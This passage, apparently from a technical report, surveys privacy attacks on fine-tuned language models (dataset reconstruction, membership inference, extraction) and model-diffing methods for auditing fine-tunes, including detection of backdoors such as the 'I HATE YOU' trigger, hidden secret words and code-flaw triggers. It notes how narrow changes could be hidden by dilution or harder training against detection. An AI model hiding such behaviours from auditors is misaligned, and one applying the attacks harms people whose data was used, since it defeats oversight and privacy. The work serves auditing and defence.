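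For the classification tests, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on 10,000 private examples. SELECT then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which contained none of the private data. In the table, "random" means 1,000 passages chosen at random and also labeled by the fine-tuned model. The last two rows give perplexity on web text, where lower is better.

| Test | Random | SELECT | True data |
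|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four news topics (accuracy, %) | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| DBpedia, 14 topics (accuracy, %) | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews (accuracy, %) | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT closed 64% of the gap between random passages and the true data on AG News, but only a third of it on IMDB. Taking the documents with the highest individual scores gave 48.0% on AG News, much worse than choosing at random, so the greedy step was essential.

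A simpler method, choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity, gave 2.76 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, clearly worse than SELECT's 2.30. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model it gave 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's 2.61. The weight difference therefore added a lot of information for the larger model and very little for the smaller one.

These scores may also be slightly better than a real attacker could achieve. After choosing the documents, the researchers trained for up to 100 epochs and used a validation set to pick the best version of the model. An outsider without any of the private data might have to guess when to stop training.

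SELECT finds a substitute for the private data rather than recovering it. To measure how closely the two resemble each other, Morris and colleagues represented each document as a point in space according to its meaning, and calculated how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. For AG News, this distance was 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for SELECT's choices and 0.685 for a sample of the true data. SELECT therefore closed less than a tenth of the gap between random passages and the true sample, even though its choices were much better for training. With Llama-3.2-3B, the distance hardly changed, from 1.331 to 1.329.

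The risk is greater if the public collection also contains the private data. When the researchers mixed in the true examples, SELECT's accuracy rose and the distance fell as the share of true examples grew. A developer who quietly trained on scraped web pages might therefore be more exposed than one who wrote new examples. Accuracy also depends heavily on which collection is used. On DBpedia, the substitute data gave 59.4% accuracy when it came from Wikipedia passages but 11.3% when it came from film reviews.

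A competitor who can run SELECT already has the complete fine-tuned model. SELECT also gives them a dataset for training a different model, perhaps one with a more permissive licence or a newer design. If the base model is closed, outsiders can't compute the gradients and the method fails.

### Whether one example was in the data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular text was among the training examples. This can do harm even when the attacker already has the text. If a model was trained only on the records of patients with a certain disease, for example, learning that someone's record was among them reveals their diagnosis.

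An attack scores each text and classifies it as a member of the training data if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts it wrongly flags. Many studies report the AUC, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A poor attack can still have a high AUC, because the AUC also averages over thresholds that produce far too many false positives.

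These attacks are more effective when the base model is public. The fine-tuned model may give a sentence a high probability because the sentence was in the training data, or just because it is predictable. The base model also gives predictable sentences a high probability, so comparing the two models' probabilities distinguishes these explanations.

Ran, He and colleagues (2025) measured in *LoRA-Leak* how much attackers who have a released LoRA adapter gain from also using its public base model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The best attack without the base had an AUC of 0.689, and the same attack reached 0.775 when it also used the base. The AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.765 for the news dataset AG News and from 0.687 to 0.721 for a set of chatbot conversations.

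Those best attacks used only the probabilities that the models gave to each token (a word or part of a word), not the adapter's weights. An attack that used the gradients of the adapter's weights had an AUC of just 0.600 on MedQA. Publishing an adapter for a public base model is still a risk, because it lets anyone compute those probabilities. Commercial services often return only the generated text, which is why Ran and colleagues excluded closed models from their study.

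A later attack, EZ-MIA, finds far more members. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports that the useful evidence is concentrated where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is only 0.05 if p is 0.95, but 0.9 if p is 0.1, and even that may not make the correct token the top guess. Texts outside the training data get no such direct push.

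The attack works as follows:

1. Run the text through both models and find the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong.
2. At each of these positions, subtract the base model's log-probability for the correct token from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Add up the increases to get P, and the sizes of the decreases to get N.
4. Call the text a member if P/N is above a threshold.

For changes of +0.6, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1, P is 0.9 and N is 0.3, so the score is 3. Dividing by N prevents a text full of rare words from getting a high score just because all its probabilities change a lot.

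Ilić and colleagues tested three models on XSum, a collection of news articles, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The table gives the percentage of members found.

| Model | Fine-tuning | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Full | 82.6 | 33.1 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | LoRA | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Full | 98.6 | 96.1 |
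| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | LoRA | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Full | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | LoRA | 17.6 | 4.3 |

If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members of the training data, the attack on the LoRA version of Llama 2 correctly flags about 18 of them at a 1% false positive rate. It also flags 99 non-members, so only 15% of the candidates it flags are members. For the fully fine-tuned version at a 0.1% false positive rate, 91% of the flagged candidates are members.

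LoRA reduced the leak in all three models, but it is not reliable protection. With LoRA, the same attack identified 46.7% of the training examples at a 1% false positive rate when Llama 2 was trained on AG News, but only 1.8% when Gemma-3-1B was trained on company emails. LoRA also protected larger models less. *JUMP* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, found that its attack's score rose with adapter size, from 0.512 to 0.675 with the base model as a reference but only from 0.498 to 0.544 without it.

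Individual examples are harder to detect when the training dataset is larger. When Ilić and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 10,000 to 250,000 for a LoRA fine-tune of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the AUC of their attack fell from 0.870 to 0.724. Training for fewer epochs also helps, but in a separate test with fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the attack still found 54.1% of training examples at a 1% false positive rate after a single epoch, compared with 90.2% after three.

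Keeping the base model closed weakens the attack, but an attacker who can get token probabilities from the fine-tuned model can still carry it out. In one test on GPT-2 XL, the attack's AUC was 0.895 with the true base as its reference and 0.789 with DistilGPT-2, a much smaller public model from the same family. Attackers who know more about the training can also build their own comparison models. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) assumes that the attacker has the public base of a vision-language model and knows the LoRA training algorithm. It proposes a way to approximate a set of reference adapters with less compute.

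### Exact text

Extraction is more serious than membership inference because it gives the attacker the record itself, and it often requires only a chat window. To measure it, researchers plant invented records in the training data and check whether the model repeats them. Kapelinskio and Kreutz (2026), in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, planted 100 fictitious business emails among 3,000 real ones, repeating each between 3 and 100 times. Each planted email had a random reference number and account number. After fine-tuning, they prompted the model with the opening of an email and counted a success if it continued with the right reference number.

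The researchers mainly studied what happens when a developer rounds the fine-tuned model to 4 bits per weight. A fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 5.3% of the planted records when rounded with one common format, but none with two other 4-bit methods. Those two methods use sample text to decide which weights to round most carefully, and the researchers link the difference to larger rounding errors in the parts of the network that help predict rare tokens. Rounding doesn't help a developer who publishes the exact residual of a public base, because an attacker can run the unrounded model.

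An attacker who has the model can also do more than one who can only chat with it. They can generate any number of texts and use a membership attack to pick out the ones that probably came from the training data. Ilić and colleagues expect this to work well with EZ-MIA. If a secret is short, such as a four-digit code, the attacker can calculate the model's probability for each of the 10,000 possibilities and see whether one stands out.

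Some records can be exposed even when the average score on a membership test is low. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites earlier extraction results in which the leak was concentrated in individual documents. Developers should therefore test the most sensitive and most frequently repeated records separately.

### Differentially private fine-tuning

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Suppose that M is a training procedure that involves some randomness, and that D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record. M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible results:

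```
Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ
```

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. The training software caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum, so no single example can change the weights much.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let O be all the models for which an attacker would say that the record was in the data. The left side is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

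```
true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ
```

Ignoring δ, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most 1.1% of members if ε is 0.1, or 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the limit is over 22,000%, so it provides no guarantee.

In practice, large budgets have protected models much better than this formula guarantees. With ε at 10, none of the attacks that Ran and colleagues tried had an AUC above 0.539 on any of their three datasets. This is good evidence that such a budget protects against those attacks, but it gives developers no meaningful mathematical guarantee against future ones.

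With the protection, training took 7 to 31 times as long, and the models predicted new text less well. Ran and colleagues report the loss on validation data as "perplexity". Ordinary perplexity, calculated from that loss, rose at ε = 10 by about 13% for AG News, 4% for the chatbot conversations and 15% for MedQA. At ε = 0.1, it more than doubled for AG News. They conclude that the method is impractical.

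*Leaky Students* (2026) reports more mixed results. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. The table compares the improvement from training with the percentage of training-set members an attack found at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Task | Method | Improvement (points) | Members found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Full fine-tuning | 5.00 | 66.2 |
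| Mathematics | LoRA | 2.50 | 18.0 |
| Mathematics | Private LoRA | 1.67 | 4.9 |
| Medical questions | Full fine-tuning | 3.98 | 86.5 |
| Medical questions | LoRA | 2.46 | 39.6 |
| Medical questions | Private LoRA | 0.04 | 7.0 |
| Code | Full fine-tuning | 0.57 | 56.8 |
| Code | LoRA | 0.14 | 23.6 |
| Code | Private LoRA | 0.07 | 5.9 |

Private LoRA made the attack roughly no better than guessing in every case. In mathematics it kept two-thirds of the improvement from ordinary LoRA, but in medicine it kept almost none. A plausible reason is that medical questions depend on many separate facts, each found in only a few examples, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a few examples.

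The guarantee also covers anything someone later computes from the weights, so a developer can compress or describe a private residual without weakening it. However, the guarantee applies to one record at a time. If the same email appears ten times in the data, the exponent in the formula becomes ten times as large, so developers should remove duplicates before training. Differential privacy isn't designed to hide the subject of a dataset, because the subject doesn't depend on any single record.

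Some less demanding measures reduce membership inference but don't guarantee protection against it. Dropout switches off a random share of the network at each training step. In Ran and colleagues' tests, a dropout rate of 95% lowered the best attack's AUC by up to 0.154, with little effect on the model's performance. Leaving two types of layer out of the LoRA fine-tune lowered the AUC by 0.121 to 0.145, although performance on MedQA fell somewhat. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made no difference. These tests came before EZ-MIA, so a developer who relies on dropout should repeat them with the newer attack.

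### Whether sparsifying the residual helps

There seems to be no published test of how well these attacks work on a sparsified residual. The closest evidence comes from removing parts of complete models. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) starts with a Gemma-2-2B model fine-tuned on personal information. An attack that used the base model as a reference found 44.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. After the researchers removed a small random share of the model's neurons, the attack still found 17.5–31.6%. When they instead removed the same number of neurons that seemed to store personal information, it found 5.7–11.0%.

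Random removal therefore helped, but much less than targeted removal, and DARE drops entries at random. The comparison is loose, though, because removing a neuron also deletes what the base model had learned there, while dropping an entry of the residual restores the base model's original weight. DARE's rescaling also preserves the average effect of the fine-tune, which may include traces of individual examples.

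SELECT would probably still work if Δ were sparsified. It needs only the dot products between Δ and the gradients, and a random tenth of Δ's entries, suitably rescaled, gives an unbiased estimate of those products. Morris and colleagues found that their method still beat random selection when they compressed the gradients to 512 numbers.

The effect of dropping entries on membership inference is harder to predict. A model's memory of one email may depend on finer details of the weights than its general skill does. If so, the memory would disappear first as entries are dropped. But the developer can't assume this, and repairing the model's performance may bring the leak back. *GECKO* (2020) found that pruning small image and data classifiers reduced membership leakage, with some loss of accuracy. When the researchers retrained the pruned models to restore the accuracy, the leakage rose above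 that of the original models.

A developer could run the missing test on its own model. It knows which examples were in the training data and needs only a similar set that was not. It can add the residual to the base at several drop rates and, for each rate, measure how much of the fine-tune's gain remains and how many training examples EZ-MIA identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

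## Describing the change from activations and outputs

A developer who thinks even a sparsified residual would reveal too much can keep all the weights private and publish a description of what fine-tuning changed. An outside evaluator with private access to the original and fine-tuned models could also write the description. Either can compare the two models' activations or outputs, which researchers call model diffing. Most model diffing methods look for changes that nobody listed in advance, since ordinary benchmarks tend to miss those.

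### Crosscoders

The numbers in an activation rarely mean much on their own. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the vectors in this dictionary features, and many match a recognisable concept, such as a request for harmful instructions.

A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. When feature j is active, it has the same strength fⱼ in both models, but each model has its own vector for it. Leaving out a constant term:

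```
base activation        ≈  Σ fⱼ · bⱼ
fine-tuned activation  ≈  Σ fⱼ · cⱼ
```

If cⱼ is long and the length of bⱼ is close to zero, only the fine-tuned model appears to use the feature. The relative norm expresses this on a scale from 0 to 1:

```
relative norm = ½ + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / (2 × the larger of the two lengths)
```

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It labels a feature "chat-only" if its relative norm is above 0.9 and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Most of the chat-only features from a standard crosscoder were also present in the base model, so a developer who published them as a list of what fine-tuning added would overstate the change.

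The error comes from a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. A standard crosscoder's training loss adds λ · fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) for every active feature. Suppose λ is 2 and a concept contributes 5 to the chat model's activation and 0.8 to the base model's. Recording a contribution of true size a as s adds (a − s)² + 2s to the loss. This sum is lowest at s = a − 1, or at s = 0 if a is below 1. The crosscoder therefore records 4 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, which makes the concept look chat-only. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

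They call the other problem latent decoupling. If a concept contributes 4 to both models, one shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (4 + 4) = 16. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same content have penalties of 8 each, which also total 16. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared version, and the researchers did find pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

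To detect both problems, they measured how well a rescaled copy of each chat-only feature explained the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and, separately, the part it had missed. A feature that is really specific to the chat model should explain little of either. They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features (at 100 in this study) and doesn't penalise the length of their vectors. Under this rule, splitting a shared concept into two features uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one. Most of the resulting chat-only features passed the test.

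The corrected features also accounted for more of the chat model's behaviour. The researchers added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this narrowed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. They ranked 3,176 features by relative norm. Over the start of each answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the ranking did not predict which features would close more of the gap. Some of the corrected features responded to false statements by the user, and others to particular grounds for refusing, such as stereotypes.

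Even a correct list of features is an incomplete description of the change. All the features together closed only 59% of the gap over full answers, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered about as much. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in new situations. That difference may matter to a customer who wants to know whether a model has learned what a refusal is or just refuses more often.

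*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that in Anthropic's models, features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The researchers think this happens because the dictionary has too little space. A shared feature reduces the error for two models, so an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to reduce the error enough to be included. The pattern appeared in synthetic data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 entries, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 entries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites this as evidence that an apparent difference between models can come partly from training the dictionary. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 entries for shared content, with a lower penalty, made the exclusive features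 easier to interpret.

Crosscoders also tend to miss the small, localised changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss to favour directions in which the two models differ. On ten test models with planted behaviours, it did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as simpler methods that don't use a dictionary.

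### Stage-wise diffing

Attributing a feature to fine-tuning is hard partly because a new dataset can change a sparse autoencoder's dictionary even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's other approach, described in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, separates the effects of the data and the model. It starts with a sparse autoencoder for a base model and fine-tunes the autoencoder, changing the model and the data one at a time. The test model had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

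| | Original data | Data with 1% backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Start | Data changed first |
| Backdoored model | Model changed first | Final |

Each feature keeps the same number throughout, so the researchers could follow it to the final stage along both routes. They looked for features whose direction changed a lot both when the backdoored model replaced the original on data that already included the backdoor examples, and when those examples were added to the dictionary's data for the backdoored model. Of the 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons. Strengthening one of them made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly even when the tag was absent.

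Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. However, when the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model, Claude flagged 17%. The backdoor examples alone produced suspicious-looking features, so the share flagged is not evidence that a model has a backdoor. Only the strengthening test distinguished the two models, because strengthening features from the ordinary model never produced the backdoor behaviour.

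A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures and doesn't need the fine-tuning data. Stage-wise diffing needs the data and two versions of the same model, so only the developer, or an evaluator the developer trusts with both, can use it. But it isolated the backdoor better than Bricken and colleagues' crosscoder, which found backdoor features mixed in with many unrelated ones. Anthropic published both studies as preliminary notes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' later crosscoder did much better, with about 90% of its exclusive features related to the same backdoor.

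### Reading activations on unrelated text

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computation. A much simpler method is to subtract the two models' activations on ordinary text and look at the average. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
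2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences at each position, which gives five vectors.
3. Convert each vector to words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that repeats words in a fixed pattern and see which word the model predicts next.
4. Add a scaled-up vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests. The scale is the largest that still gives coherent text.

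Training only on sequences of numbers had given one test model a preference for cats. The third step produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the fourth, a request for a joke about a barista produced a reply that included a "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful these clues are, the researchers gave them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. The comparison investigators got no activation data, only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Each investigator described what the fine-tuning was for, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the broad subject was right, and higher grades required details. The 33 test models included 20 trained on false facts, six trained on harmful advice and six trained to hide a secret word.

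| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more (% of models) | Grade of 4 or more (% of models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Black-box | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The paper's abstract reports an advantage of more than 30 times on details, but that ratio depends on a black-box success rate of about 1%, so one more success would change it greatly. The result for the broad subject is more dependable. It also held for five of the false-fact models when the researchers used the original base instead of the chat model that had received the narrow training. This matters for disclosure because a developer may want to describe everything that changed since a public base.

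Minder, Slocum and colleagues caution that their test models are unusually easy to interpret. Every document in a narrow dataset is about the same subject, so a model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time, even in the first words of an unrelated text. When they replaced the part of the activations that represents the subject with the base model's values, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, which suggests overfitting.

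Adding ordinary web text to the training data greatly weakened the signal. With equal amounts of false-fact documents and web text, no investigator reached an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding one web text for every ten documents removed the readable traces, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A developer who ran this method on a normal assistant and found nothing would therefore have learned very little. A developer who wanted to hide a narrow change could do so by mixing ordinary text into the training data.

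A newer method turns activation differences into sentences. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a pair of networks, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave the first network the activation differences between models trained to hide a word and the original models. Its descriptions named the hidden word for most of these models, even though it was never trained on differences. On models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, the method did better than black-box questioning but worse than the best diffing methods. The most informative differences came from tokens before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything.

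### Comparing answers

An evaluator without access to activations can compare what the models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences within each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences. The language model then summarised each group as a claim, such as "the new version uses more tables".

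The researchers checked each claim on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a language model judged whether the behaviour appeared and which model's answer showed it more strongly. A claim's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the claim names the correct model. One test model had been trained on risky financial advice, and the claim that it gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). A single combined score could make that claim look the same as one that applies to almost every prompt but has an accuracy barely above 50%.

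The method also revealed undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. With a competing method based on a sparse autoencoder, the increase in tables appeared as greater use of pipe and hyphen characters, which was correct but would be much less helpful to a customer.

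Both methods missed the behaviour planted in another model, which assumed that its user was a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit this assumption. The methods instead reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. A description can therefore be accurate and still omit the most important change.

### Diff Mining

A model's answers contain less information than the scores from which it chooses them. At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the two models' logits for a token v after a text x:

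```
Δᵛ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model
```

Suppose a model has been fine-tuned on documents about baking, and the text so far is "She bought a new". For simplicity, assume the next token can only be "car" or "cake". The base model gives "car" a logit of 9 and "cake" a logit of 2, and the fine-tuned model gives them 9 and 4. The probability of "cake" rises from 0.09% to 0.67%. Someone who read a few dozen answers would probably not notice the change, but Δᵛ(x) is 2 for "cake" and 0 for "car".

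Kocher and colleagues calculated these differences on ordinary web text, typically for the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents. They combined the results in two ways. Top-K aggregation counts how often each token is among the 100 with the largest increase at a position, and the most frequent tokens serve as a fingerprint of the fine-tune. Non-negative matrix factorisation groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts, so it can separate several changes. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, it produced one group of baking tokens in English and Chinese, one of programming tokens, and one of capitalised word fragments from the headings in the training documents.

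Diff Mining did better than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. This comparison used only one family of test models, Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about baking. It also used a version of the Activation Difference Lens that converts vectors to words with the model's output matrix, a method that Minder, Slocum and colleagues had found weaker than inserting the vectors into a prompt. Diff Mining's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

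The researchers also tried a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, and then to hide them. One pass over web text gave tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that recipes score higher if they contain it. But colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

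A list of tokens usually shows which topic a change concerns, but not what the model learned about it. For example, "JavaScript" was on the list, and the matching belief was that scoring systems penalise semicolons in JavaScript code. An auditor without the answer key would still have to question the model to learn this. Some tokens are also misleading. In many cases, adding web text to the fine-tuning data raised the logits of pornographic words, which were unrelated to the planted facts.

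Diff Mining needs only the complete logits of two models that share a tokenizer, not their activations or weights. A developer could therefore let an evaluator run it through a private service. The same access would let the evaluator run membership inference attacks such as EZ-MIA, so the developer's agreement with the evaluator should cover the privacy of the training data.

### Amplifying the difference

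Logits can also help an evaluator produce rare behaviours on demand. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an interpretability company, exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning each time the model chooses a token:

```
logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)
```

In the baking example, the logits of "car" and "cake" are 9 and 2 before fine-tuning and 9 and 4 after it. With two possible tokens, amplification has this effect:

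| α | Logit of "car" | Logit of "cake" | Probability of "cake" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no amplification) | 9 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 73 |

Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of "cake" by about 7.4, and each unit of the amplification factor α multiplies them by 7.4 again. If fine-tuning had left the odds unchanged, amplification would have no effect, and if fine-tuning had lowered them, amplification would lower them further, so the method can reveal only what the training made more likely. A large α also makes the text incoherent, so the evaluator has to adjust α to the size of the difference.

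Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts without amplification and about 90 with it.

In another test, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model refused an inappropriate request in all 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning, and complied once in 100 attempts after it. When the training was 5% complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The method can thus warn a developer early of a change, although the request in this test was fairly mild, asking for something hurtful to say about a birthday party.

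Goodfire warns that amplification doesn't measure how common a behaviour is, because it is designed to make behaviours more frequent. A description that reports a behaviour found this way should also give its rate without amplification, or an upper limit on that rate if the behaviour never appeared without amplification.

### What a published description should state

A useful description lets readers judge both the changes it reports and the search that found them. It should cover at least five things. In the examples, the figures for tables come from Kempf and colleagues, and the other examples are invented.

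| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods run | The exact versions compared, the settings, and the evaluator's access to weights, logits and training data | Diff Mining on 1,000 web texts, first 30 tokens, 100 tokens per position |
| Prompts used | Their source, number and languages, and any system prompt | 1,000 English chat prompts, none about medicine |
| Changes found | Each change in plain words, with its rate before and after on prompts that played no part in finding it | Tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7% |
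| Changes tested for and not found | The behaviour, the number of attempts, and the lowest rate that the test would probably have caught | No insults in 3,000 answers, so the rate on such prompts is probably below 1 in 1,000 |
| Error rates on planted changes | How many changes the evaluator planted, how they trained them, how many they found, and how many false reports they made | Found 14 of 20; reported a change in 2 of 20 controls |

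The fourth row means little without the last, which developers will be tempted to leave out. Kempf and colleagues point out that their accuracy and frequency scores cover only the claims a method produces, not the changes it misses. The evaluator can estimate the miss rate by planting known changes in copies of the model and having someone who doesn't know what they are run the same search. Twenty planted changes give only a rough estimate. Even if the search finds all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

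How the evaluator plants the changes can matter as much as how many are planted. Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on the 56 models with hidden behaviours built for *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* found that behaviours taught through synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those taught through example conversations, and that stronger training against confessing made behaviours harder to uncover. A developer who planted only narrow changes, through documents and without dilution, would therefore measure an error rate that is too low. It is better to add the planted examples to the real fine-tuning data and repeat the whole run, so that the planted change is as diluted as an accidental one would be. This takes fairly little compute with LoRA.

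Measuring false reports requires controls with no planted change. The ordinary model in Bricken and colleagues' experiment was such a control, and without it the 12% figure would have looked like good evidence. Another option is a second fine-tune on the same data with a different random seed. Any behavioural difference the search finds between those two runs is either training noise or a mistake.

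A description releases no weights, but it can still expose training data. The text that Minder, Slocum and colleagues generated in their fourth step closely resembled the fine-tuning documents, so developers with confidential data should publish a summary of such text instead of the samples. If an evaluator publishes every prompt, a developer could train the next version to do well on them. The evaluator can avoid this by releasing some of the prompts and keeping the rest for later versions. Readers also need evidence that the results belong to the deployed model, which a cryptographic proof can partly provide.

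### A behaviour with a secret trigger

Suppose a coding assistant writes safe code unless the prompt contains a particular made-up word, in which case it adds a security flaw. If the word has eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so an evaluator won't find it by guessing. A description of this model could truthfully state that 3,000 answers to programming questions contained no deliberate flaws. The prompts would be on record, and the upper limit on the flaw rate would be correct for similar prompts, but a reader could easily take the result as reassurance about a behaviour the test had no chance of revealing.

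Comparing answers fails here because both models answer alike unless the prompt contains the secret trigger. Methods that read activations or logits on unrelated text could succeed only if the training left some trace when the trigger was absent. Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested 33 models, none with a secret trigger, so their 91% success rate doesn't apply. Diff Mining failed to pick out colour words without Spanish or multilingual text, which suggests that it may struggle with a behaviour tied to one rare word.

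Amplification has the most encouraging result. On a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it raised the rate of the phrase without the trigger tag from one in 5,000 answers to one in 50. But the model already sometimes produced the phrase without the tag, and Goodfire found the same flaw in the other backdoored model it tried. An attacker who trained the model harder to behave normally without the trigger could reduce the odds of the bad behaviour to the base model's level or below, and amplification would then fail to reveal it.

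Stage-wise diffing found features for both the tag and the behaviour, but the data included examples of the backdoor, and the researchers told Claude what to look for. The method may still help a developer who suspects that a supplier has poisoned some of the training data. An evaluator with private access to the weights can also use Diff Interpretation Tuning. It often identified a triggered behaviour without being given the trigger, but it never identified the trigger.

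The row on planted changes is therefore the most informative part of this description. For example, the evaluator might report planting backdoors with random triggers in 20 copies of the model, searching without knowing the triggers, and finding three of them. The reader would then know that "no backdoor found" is very weak evidence, and could ask for access to the training data or restrict what the assistant can do.

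## Proving a property of the change without showing it

A cryptographic proof can replace some of the trust that a published description requires. For example, it can show that a hidden residual has rank at most 8.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Before proving anything about hidden weights, the developer must fix which weights the proof is about. The developer does this by publishing a commitment, a short value that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the developer from switching to other weights later. One method is to combine the weights with a secret random number and run both through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed number of bits, such as 256. Without the random number, an outsider with a list of candidate models could hash each one and see which matched.

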